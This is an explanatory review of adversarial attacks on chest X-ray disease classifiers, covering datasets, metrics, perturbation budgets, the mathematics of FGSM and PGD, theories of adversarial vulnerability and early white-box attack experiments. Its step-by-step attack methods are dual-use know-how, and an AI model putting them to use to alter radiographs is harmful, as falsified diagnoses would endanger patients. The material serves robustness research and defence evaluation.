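# Adversarial perturbations in chest X-ray classifiers: gradient attacks, and whether smoothing or ensembling restores safety

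## Chest X-ray classifiers and the kinds of attack and defence

A chest X-ray classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a chest radiograph and outputs a probability for each disease on a fixed list. Developers offer these programs to sort a radiologist's worklist, flag urgent cases, and provide a second reading where radiologists are scarce. As with other image classifiers, someone who can alter the image can often find a change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, that moves the output to a wrong diagnosis. Researchers call this change an adversarial perturbation.

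Two common defences are smoothing and ensemble voting. Whether either one restores accuracy under attack to a clinically acceptable level depends in large part on definitions, because each name covers more than one method and "accuracy under attack" means little without a stated task, attacker and perturbation size.

### What goes in and what comes out

The best-known chest X-ray classifier is *CheXNet*, which Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained to detect pneumonia. On 420 test radiographs, it scored higher than the average of four radiologists. It is a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network of image filters in which later layers directly receive the outputs of many earlier layers. The design is old for the field, but researchers still use it as a test subject. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, attack a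 DenseNet and two other architectures. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, use CheXNet to illustrate what a medical image classifier does.

A radiograph usually measures around 2000 × 3000 pixels. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, resized the images in their public collection to 1024 × 1024, and Rajpurkar and colleagues shrank them again to 224 × 224 for CheXNet. CheXNet started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday colour photographs, so it takes three colour channels as input. A radiograph has only shades of grey, so the usual fix is to stack three copies of it, as *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) describes. The input is then 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Finally, normalisation subtracts the average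 ImageNet pixel value from each number and divides the result by the ImageNet standard deviation.

Laboratory attacks usually change those 150,528 numbers directly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that this assumption about access is common and often implicit. An intruder in a hospital network would more likely have to alter the full-size file in a way that survives the shrinking. A laboratory attack can also alter the three copies differently, which no greyscale file could reproduce.

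The first version of CheXNet produced a single number, the probability of pneumonia. The second produced 14 probabilities, one for each finding in its training data. The task is multi-label, meaning that findings can occur together, so the probabilities need not add up to one. Infiltration, for example, often appears with effusion (fluid around the lung) or atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). *TorchXRayVision* (2021), which describes an open-source library of pretrained chest X-ray networks, extends the list to 18 outputs. These come from *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), which manually matched labels across several datasets using their descriptions.

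In a one-label task the classes exclude each other, so the network picks one. The standard case here is COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, built such a classifier by giving a DenseNet-121 a new final layer with three outputs. *Hyperparameter Optimization for COVID-19 Chest X-Ray Classification* (2022) describes converting a multi-label network the same way, by replacing its 18-output layer with one that has two or four outputs.

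The definition of a successful attack depends on whether the classes are exclusive. With three exclusive classes, an attack succeeds if the top class becomes wrong. With 14 findings that can occur together, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible answers, and researchers have to decide which changes count. Pal and colleagues require every disease that is present to come out as absent, and ignore the other labels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) uses a ranking instead. Its k-robust accuracy is the fraction of the k most probable labels under attack that belong to the top k true labels. An attack that leaves a true effusion in the output but adds a hernia with a higher probability fails by Pal and colleagues' rule, but succeeds by k-robust accuracy with k = 1.

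### The datasets

Four public collections recur in this literature.

- **ChestX-ray14**, the enlarged version of ChestX-ray8, holds 112,120 frontal radiographs of 30,805 patients. Wang and colleagues extracted its 14 labels from radiologists' reports with text-mining software, and 60,412 of the images have none of the 14 findings.
- **CheXpert** holds 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, marked each of 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain.
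- **PadChest** holds more than 160,000 images of 67,000 patients at a Spanish hospital. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, labelled 174 findings, with physicians annotating 27% of the reports by hand and a neural network the remainder.
- **COVID-QU-Ex** holds 33,920 images, which Tahir, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Infection Localization and Severity Grading from Chest X-ray Images*, divide into 11,956 COVID-19, 11,263 other pneumonia and 10,701 normal.

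Labels taken from reports are not confirmed diagnoses. In CheXpert's training set, "uncertain" is almost twice as common as "positive" for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Ghamizi and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether an attack has caused an error when radiologists would disagree about the original image.

Tahir and colleagues assembled COVID-QU-Ex from scattered repositories. A single repository supplied 10,814 of the COVID-19 images, while the normal images came from elsewhere. A network could partly learn to tell the repositories apart, and an attack might then disturb the cues it uses to do so as much as any sign of disease. Papers also report different sizes for the dataset. *Robust and Interpretable COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest X-ray Images using Adversarial Training* (2023) gives the same total as Tahir and colleagues, 33,920 images,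 split into 21,715 for training, 5,417 for validation and 6,788 for testing. Gabriel and Yusuf give a total of 85,318, which probably includes the mask files that mark out lungs and infections.

### Measures

Accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right. In a three-class task with classes of equal size, random guessing gives about 33%. Accuracy is misleading when a finding is rare. ChestX-ray14 lists pneumonia in 1,353 of its 112,120 images, so a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 98.8% accurate but miss every pneumonia case.

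Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the classifier flags. It depends on the threshold above which a probability counts as a "yes", and multi-label systems need a separate threshold for each disease. *TorchXRayVision* describes choosing the threshold that maximises the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Pal and colleagues instead maximise the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. An attacker only has to push a probability across the threshold, so whether a perturbation succeeds can depend on how the threshold was chosen.

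AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. CheXNet's AUROC on unattacked images was 0.768 for pneumonia and 0.937 for emphysema. Values clearly below 0.5 mean that the classifier tends to rank patients with the disease below those without it, which is rare in ordinary use but can result from an attack.

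Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack. Ghamizi and colleagues treat it as one minus the attack's success rate, which is correct only if both figures cover the same images. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether to count attacks on images that the classifier already got wrong. Robust accuracy also tends to overstate robustness, because researchers usually can't compute the worst possible perturbation exactly and instead report the result of the strongest attack they tried.

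Zhang and colleagues prefer to measure probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations within a size limit that leave the answer correct. They argue that it is closer to real clinical conditions than the worst case is. That seems right for blurred or badly exposed images, but probabilistic robustness is much less reassuring against a person who is looking for a failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

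### How large is a perturbation?

Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one, and δ = x′ − x for the perturbation. The attacker may use any δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. There are two usual ways to measure size:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the total Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

Two changes with similar ℓ2 norms can have very different ℓ∞ norms. On a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), moving all 150,528 input numbers by 1/255, one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of √150,528 / 255, about 1.52. Turning only one pixel from black to white in all three copies of the image gives an ℓ2 norm of √3, about 1.73, but an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest value possible. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest gradient attack, makes the first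 kind of change. It moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the model's error.

Neither norm measures what a radiologist would notice, and Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

The units of ε cause more trouble than the choice of norm. Ghamizi and colleagues state their budgets as fractions of the full intensity range, from 0.5/255 to 8/255, which is unambiguous. A bare decimal is not, because it depends on the scale of the pixels when the attack acts on them. ImageNet normalisation divides by about 0.225 and so stretches the range from 1 to about 4.4. *TorchXRayVision* specifies pixel values from −1024 to 1024, and remarks that the origin of this range is arbitrary. The same ε =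 0.021 then means quite different things:

| Pixel scale | Width of full range | ε = 0.021 as share of range | In units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 2.1% | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-normalised | about 4.4 | about 0.47% | about 1.2 |
| 0 to 255 | 255 | 0.008% | 0.02 |
| −1024 to 1024 | 2048 | 0.001% | 0.003 |

Gabriel and Yusuf describe their ε of 0.021 as 2.1% of the full intensity range, but they also normalise their images with the ImageNet statistics. If they applied the attack after normalising, as the order of their steps suggests, the true change in intensity was between a fifth and a quarter of the stated one, and the model is more fragile than the stated budget implies. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* describes rescaling each radiograph by its own mean and variance, after which a fixed ε corresponds to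 a different change in pixel intensity for each radiograph.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the network's weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, for example by having the training data but not the model. The categories vary between papers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" category for attackers with no knowledge and no direct access, whom Ghamizi and colleagues would count as black-box.

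Ghamizi and colleagues consider white-box access to a particular hospital's model unrealistic and complain that only five of the 16 chest X-ray studies they reviewed tested anything else. Carlini and colleagues still recommend white-box tests, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. A model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. White-box attacks on radiograph classifiers also matter in practice because anyone can download the TorchXRayVision weights, so an attacker would already know part of any product built on them.

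Attacks also differ in whether they account for the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of it. Suppose a hospital filters every image before classification. A non-adaptive test computes the perturbation against the network alone and then applies the filter, while an adaptive attacker computes it against the filter and network together. Carlini and colleagues regard the non-adaptive test as necessary but "of very limited utility", since real attackers can be expected to adapt.

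### Two meanings of "smoothing", two of "ensemble"

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the network then classifies the single blurred image. The averaging is meant to smooth out the fine pattern of the perturbation, but it does not guarantee that the classifier will resist an attack. It also smooths out fine anatomy, and in a 224 × 224 image each pixel already covers a patch of the original at least nine pixels wide.

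Randomised smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the radiograph, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. In the notation of *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024), the smoothed classifier is G(x) = argmax_c P[F(x + δ) = c], where F is the original network, c runs over the possible classes and δ is noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The smoothed classifier's answer provably cannot change within a certain ℓ2 distance of the image, called the certified radius. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) states, the method requires the original network to classify well under noise.

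Papers use "Gaussian smoothing" for both blurring and randomised smoothing because both methods average with Gaussian weights. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels within one image, while randomised smoothing averages the classifier's answers over neighbouring images. Pal and colleagues, and Gabriel and Yusuf, use the term for a blur filter, while *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) uses it for the noise method. The meaning of σ also differs. For a blur, σ = 1 is a width of one pixel, but for randomised smoothing with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale, it is noise with a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white.

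"Ensemble" is used just as loosely. Gabriel and Yusuf's "ensemble voting" is augmentation voting, in which the same network classifies five copies of the image, randomly flipped left to right or shifted by up to five pixels, and the majority decides. A model ensemble combines several separately trained networks, so an attacker has to fool most of them with one perturbation. It is often unclear how separate the networks are. Irvin and colleagues combined 30 saved versions of their CheXpert model, but these came from three training runs, ten from each, and all used the DenseNet-121 architecture, so they may well share many errors.

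Augmentation voting is more like randomised smoothing than like a model ensemble, because it also puts altered copies of one image through one network and counts the answers. The Gaussian noise used in smoothing has a known distribution over every pixel, and the proof of the certified radius depends on that distribution. The handful of flips and shifts used in augmentation voting provides no comparable basis for a proof.

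## Theory: how a gradient step changes a diagnosis

Training a neural network requires a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the correct labels. Training software computes the gradient of the loss, meaning its slope with respect to each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can use the same software to hold the weights fixed, compute the slope with respect to each pixel, and adjust the pixels slightly to raise the loss.

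### One step: FGSM

Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on a radiograph x with correct labels y, and g = ∇x J for its gradient with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

The attacker can't change the first term, so the aim is to make Σ gᵢδᵢ as large as possible without moving any pixel by more than ε. Each pixel makes its own separate contribution, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. Either way the pixel contributes ε|gᵢ|. The attacked image is therefore

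x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y)),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ|gᵢ|. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this as FGSM. If the loss really were linear, no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ budget could do better. The sign function throws away the size of each slope, so a pixel that barely matters moves as far as one that matters a lot. An ℓ∞ budget makes this free. Under an ℓ2 budget the best step is proportional to the gradient itself, which spends most of the change on the steepest pixels.

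FGSM needs only one gradient computation per image. The method is exact for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the pixels through an S-shaped curve. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks the formula is approximate but often good enough. Changing each pixel by a single grey level changed the output of GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs.

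### Many small steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with a series of smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇x J(θ, xᵗ, y))],

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the result back within the budget. In full:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
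2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds. A thorough attacker also restarts from other random points and keeps the worst result.

One large step can raise the loss less than many small ones because the gradient gives the slope only at the starting point. Suppose the loss rises as a certain pixel brightens by up to three grey levels, then falls. With a budget of eight levels, FGSM moves the pixel by all eight and may leave the loss lower than it was at the start. PGD with steps of two overshoots the peak slightly, then steps back. Pixels also interact, so a change in one part of the image can reverse the slope in another, and FGSM can't adjust for this because it computes the gradient only once.

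Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with ε = 8 on a 0-to-255 scale. A network they had trained to resist attacks kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. They also criticised an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so the 70% figure reflected the weakness of the attack.

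The gap between FGSM and PGD can be much wider on radiographs. Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, attacked a DenseNet-121 with a mean AUROC of 0.878 over six CheXpert labels. FGSM cut this to 0.298 and PGD to 0.027, which is an almost complete reversal of the ranking. Nearly all of the drop under PGD came in about the first ten steps. But their budget was ε = 0.3, which on a 0-to-1 scale is about 76 grey levels. Anyone would see a change that large, and a single step that long is especially likely to overshoot. The gap is probably smaller for perturbations too small for a radiologist to notice.

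PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation either. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all similar. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better, but they accept that rare, isolated points with higher loss may exist.

### Equal size, unequal harm

Suppose a classifier scores pneumonia as a weighted sum of the pixels, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, and reports pneumonia when s is above zero. The radiograph has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels on a 0-to-1 scale, counting each pixel once rather than once per colour channel. Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and ε is 0.0214, about five and a half grey levels.

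An attacker who wants a false alarm brightens each pixel that has a positive weight and darkens the rest. Each pixel adds only 0.0214 × 0.001 = 0.0000214 to the score, but the 50,176 contributions are all positive and add up to about 1.07.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, each pixel still shifts the score by 0.0000214, but in a random direction, so the shifts mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the sum of d such shifts grows only in proportion to √d, so here it is 224 × 0.0000214, or about 0.005.

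| Perturbation | Largest change to a pixel (ℓ∞) | Total length (ℓ2) | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs matched to the weights | 0.0214 | 4.79 | 1.07 |
| Random signs | 0.0214 | 4.79 | about 0.005 (one standard deviation) |

The two perturbations have the same size by either norm, but one moves the score √d = 224 times as far as the other typically does. A perturbation's size limits the harm it can do, and within that limit the harm depends on how closely its direction matches the weights.

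If s is the log-odds of pneumonia, a healthy patient with s = −0.5 has a predicted probability of 38%. The matched perturbation raises this to 64% and produces a false diagnosis, while a perturbation with random signs typically moves it by a tenth of a percentage point. Probabilistic robustness, Zhang and colleagues' preferred measure, is therefore practically 100% for this image, even though the classifier gets the worst case wrong.

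The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. If 60% are correct, the shift is (0.6 − 0.4) × 1.07, or about 0.21, which is still about 45 times the typical effect of random signs. A rough estimate of the gradient, perhaps from a similar network, can therefore be useful.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of the √d ratio. For a linear classifier, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the shortest one that changes the answer. The same holds for non-linear classifiers if the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, is nearly flat. If an attacker is limited to m randomly chosen directions but can pick the worst combination of them, the factor falls to √(d/m), so with 1% of the dimensions the perturbation needs to be only ten times the minimum length. An intruder whose changes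 have to survive when a full-size radiograph is shrunk also lacks full control of the 50,176 pixels. Those restrictions aren't random, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but it suggests that partial control may be enough.

Experiments on radiographs broadly agree with the theory. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) trained two networks to separate "disease" from "no disease" in ChestX-ray14. The networks classified 70% and 73% of 200 unattacked test images correctly. With full access to the network, each of five gradient attacks cut accuracy to 1% or less. The researchers also tested Gaussian noise, searching for the smallest amount that would change each answer. This reduced accuracy only to 32% and 30%, and the noise was mostly easy to see.

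Training on random noise therefore gives little protection against an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits after randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. A network trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%. The √d argument applies to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Blur, bad exposure and other ordinary image faults change many pixels together, so the argument doesn't show that they are harmless.

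### Where the linear picture fails

Most deep networks, including DenseNet-121, are built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. These units make the network piecewise linear, which means that the space of possible images divides into a vast number of regions, and the network is exactly linear inside each region but not across them.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, devised a method for finding every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one of a network's linear regions into another. On a strict reading of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. In networks that classify small images, Sotoudeh and Thakur found many crossings between the two. For a normally trained network, the crossings were typically 1.36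 times as dense as along a random direction. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

That conclusion seems a little too strong, because a gradient that kept its direction but grew to three and a half times its length would also differ by 250%, and it would help the attacker. The result does rule out using the slope at the original image to predict how far a deep network's score will move, so the worked example's arithmetic doesn't apply to CheXNet.

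Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that, in networks trained to resist attacks, an input moved the same distance crosses up to five times fewer linear regions. These networks are therefore closer to linear, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear function with a gentle slope is hard to attack, so steepness probably matters more than linearity.

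The linear approximation becomes less accurate as perturbations grow. Mądry and colleagues report that FGSM comes close to PGD when ε is small, but that as ε grows, the perturbations PGD finds align less with the original gradient, and some even point against it. When they trained networks on FGSM images with a large ε, the networks learned to recognise that narrow set of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. A high score against FGSM alone may therefore mean only that the first gradient is misleading.

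### Why such directions exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations work because networks behave nearly linearly around an image, and in high dimensions many tiny changes add up. Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to extreme non-linearity and overfitting. The best evidence from Goodfellow's group is that different models tend to make the same mistakes. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, which is more agreement than random quirks of one network would produce.

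Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute the linear explanation, which does have a gap. The attacker's shift grows with the number of pixels, but the ordinary score is also a sum over pixels and can grow too. The diagnosis changes only if the shift exceeds the distance between the score and the threshold, and the number of pixels alone doesn't determine whether it does.

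In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and a useful feature is non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will rely on patterns that predict the label even if they are fragile and no human sees them.

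"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong to a human. Each image had been perturbed slightly until another network misclassified it, then given that false label. A photograph of a dog perturbed until it was classified as a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". The new network was then tested on unmodified photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it scored 63.3% when the false labels were chosen at random and 43.7% when each class always received the same false label, which made the visible content misleading. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that really predict the class. An equivalent test for radiographs would be to perturb pneumonia images until a classifier labels them as normal, train a new network on such images with the label "normal", and see whether it can classify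 unmodified ones.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that fragile features may not be the only cause. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations that a new network cannot use to learn to classify, and Goh, who found that a small part of the 63.3% could come from robust features that leaked into the altered images. Later papers develop both points. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful in general, because the evidence for them comes from networks trained on labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit fragile features from adversarial "bugs" that do not.

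*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a third account, based on errors in random noise. Noisy copies of an image are made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of these copies wrong, the nearest error lies at an ℓ2 distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the clean image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a 50,176-pixel radiograph is nearly a hundred times as far away, at 0.1 × 224 = 22.4, so even rare errors in noise imply an error very close to the clean image.

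Ford and colleagues found that real networks for photographs roughly follow this formula. It predicted an error at a distance of 0.081 in one CIFAR-10 example, where PGD found one at 0.159, and at 0.246 in an ImageNet example, where PGD found one at 0.189. In practice, errors under noise imply that an adversarial error is nearby, but the absence of errors under noise does not rule one out, because a noise test can easily be too mild to find any. In the worked example above, an attacker can cross the threshold from s = −0.5 with ε of about 0.01. Gaussian noise would cross it in 1% of copies only with a σ of about 0.96, which is nearly the full range from black to white.

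These explanations are largely compatible. Local linearity explains how tiny changes add up, fragile features explain why a network is sensitive in particular directions, and errors under noise explain how close the boundary must be. Similar models would share weaknesses under either of the first two explanations, so the transfer of attacks between models isn't evidence for one over the other.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that there is still no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one also changes others. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they tested only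 whether training for robustness changed superposition, and it did. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also show in synthetic settings that superposition is sufficient to create vulnerability, and present this as a complement to older explanations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead traces the problem to the very high dimension of the sets of inputs that a network assigns to the same concept.

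### From theorems to a clinical model

Even an untrained network can have fragile directions. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks, the family that includes DenseNet-121, with random weights and a yes-or-no answer given by the sign of the output. They prove it is very likely that the output is at most some constant a in size, the gradient at the image has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length is then at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips.

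A single gradient step provably succeeds with a probability of at least 95% on a network with random weights. For typical images, the step's length is on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image and d is its number of pixels. For 50,176 pixels, that is 1/224 of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture. Random weights contain no features of pneumonia or anything else, so fragile features can't fully explain why these attacks work. But the proof covers only untrained networks with smooth units and a fixed number of layers, so it doesn't apply to a trained DenseNet-121, which has neither random weights nor smooth units.

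Other theorems go further and imply that adversarial examples are inevitable for any classifier in high dimensions. They assume that the images of each class spread widely over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes. Each class occupied a share of the space that shrank exponentially as resolution rose. With realistic values, one well-known lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example fell below zero, which made it uninformative.

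Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution. For one network, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the seed pictures fell tenfold as resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry and data or network design.

There is good reason in theory to expect that small changes in certain directions can alter a chest X-ray classifier's diagnosis, but theory alone can't predict how often a particular classifier will fail. The failure rate depends on how steep the loss is around real radiographs and how far the scores lie from their thresholds. In the worked example, weights of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 would cut the attacker's shift from 1.07 to 0.107, and the healthy patient with s = −0.5 would keep the correct diagnosis. Steepness and distance from the threshold must be measured on the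 trained model, and they may well make medical images more vulnerable than photographs.

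## Attack experiments on chest X-ray models

Researchers began attacking chest X-ray classifiers in controlled experiments in 2018. With full access to the network, they could reduce accuracy to or near zero, and later work has mostly confirmed this. The evidence is much less clear on how much models differ in robustness and how well attacks work on a model the attacker can't inspect, partly because some of the larger studies don't report scores on unattacked images.

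### The first experiments

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers for retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest radiographs. For the chest model, they retrained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to distinguish pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) from "no finding" in ChestX-ray14. On unattacked test images, it had an accuracy of 94.9% and an AUROC of 0.937. Twenty steps of PGD with ε = 0.02 brought both to zero, so the model ranked every pneumothorax image below every "no finding" image. Its average confidence rose from 96.1% to 100%, so a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a radiologist would not have caught the errors.

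Finlayson and colleagues judged the changes imperceptible but did not give the pixel scale for ε. An ε of 0.02 is about five grey levels on a 0-to-1 scale and half that on a scale from −1 to 1.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried a wider range of attacks on two weaker models, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large. Besides the five gradient attacks, they tested two that need only the model's output probabilities and three that need only its predicted class. Changing a single pixel failed on every image. The researchers attributed this to the lack of colour, though one pixel in a large image also has very little effect on the output. Local search, which looks for sensitive pixels by trial and error, reduced accuracy to 65% for one network and 32% for the other. Gaussian blur reduced it to 4% and 6%, but visibly degraded most of the images.

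Each of these attacks searched for the smallest change that would flip the classifier's prediction, with no fixed limit ε on its size. The near-zero accuracies under gradient attack therefore show that such a change existed for almost every image, but not how many of those changes would fall within a given ε.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tested whether replacing max pooling with average pooling would help. Pooling layers shrink an image as it passes through a network by summarising each small neighbourhood, either by its largest value (max pooling) or by its mean (average pooling). The group expected averaging to weaken attacks that rely on a few extreme pixels. In NASNet-Large, it stopped the local search attack completely and raised accuracy under random noise from 30% to 48%. In Inception-ResNet-v2, it lowered accuracy under noise from 32% to 14%. It made no useful difference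 to either network against gradient attacks with full access to the model, so it is a poor candidate for a defence.

### Class number and steepness

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how small a perturbation could be and still work. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ChestX-ray14 with two classes (no finding and pneumothorax), then added masses, then nodules. Accuracy under white-box attack was as follows:

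| Attack | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3/255 | 16.3% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.3/255 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 1/255 | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attack was more effective on models with more classes, at least at the smaller budget. The four-class model was less accurate to begin with, which explains part of the gap under attack, but FGSM at 0.3/255 left the two-class model with 17% of its original accuracy and the four-class model with under 4%. An extra class gives the attacker another possible wrong answer, and a mass and a nodule differ mainly in size. Ghamizi and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that vulnerability seems to decrease with more labels, which is the opposite of the result.

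A change of 0.3/255 is 0.3 of a grey level in an 8-bit image, so rounding each pixel to a whole grey level would erase it. Hospital files often store finer gradations, which could preserve it. Ma and colleagues rescaled their images to run from −1 to 1. If they applied ε on that scale, the actual changes were half as large as stated.

However, the two-class baseline model had an AUROC of only 0.61 despite its 94% accuracy, while Finlayson and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.937 with the same architecture on nearly the same task. Including masses added only about 3,100 images to the dataset, bringing it to around 65,000, which suggests that most of the images are healthy. The classifier may have achieved its high accuracy mostly by labelling images "no finding", so its vulnerability to attack may not be typical of a model that has learned to recognise a pneumothorax.

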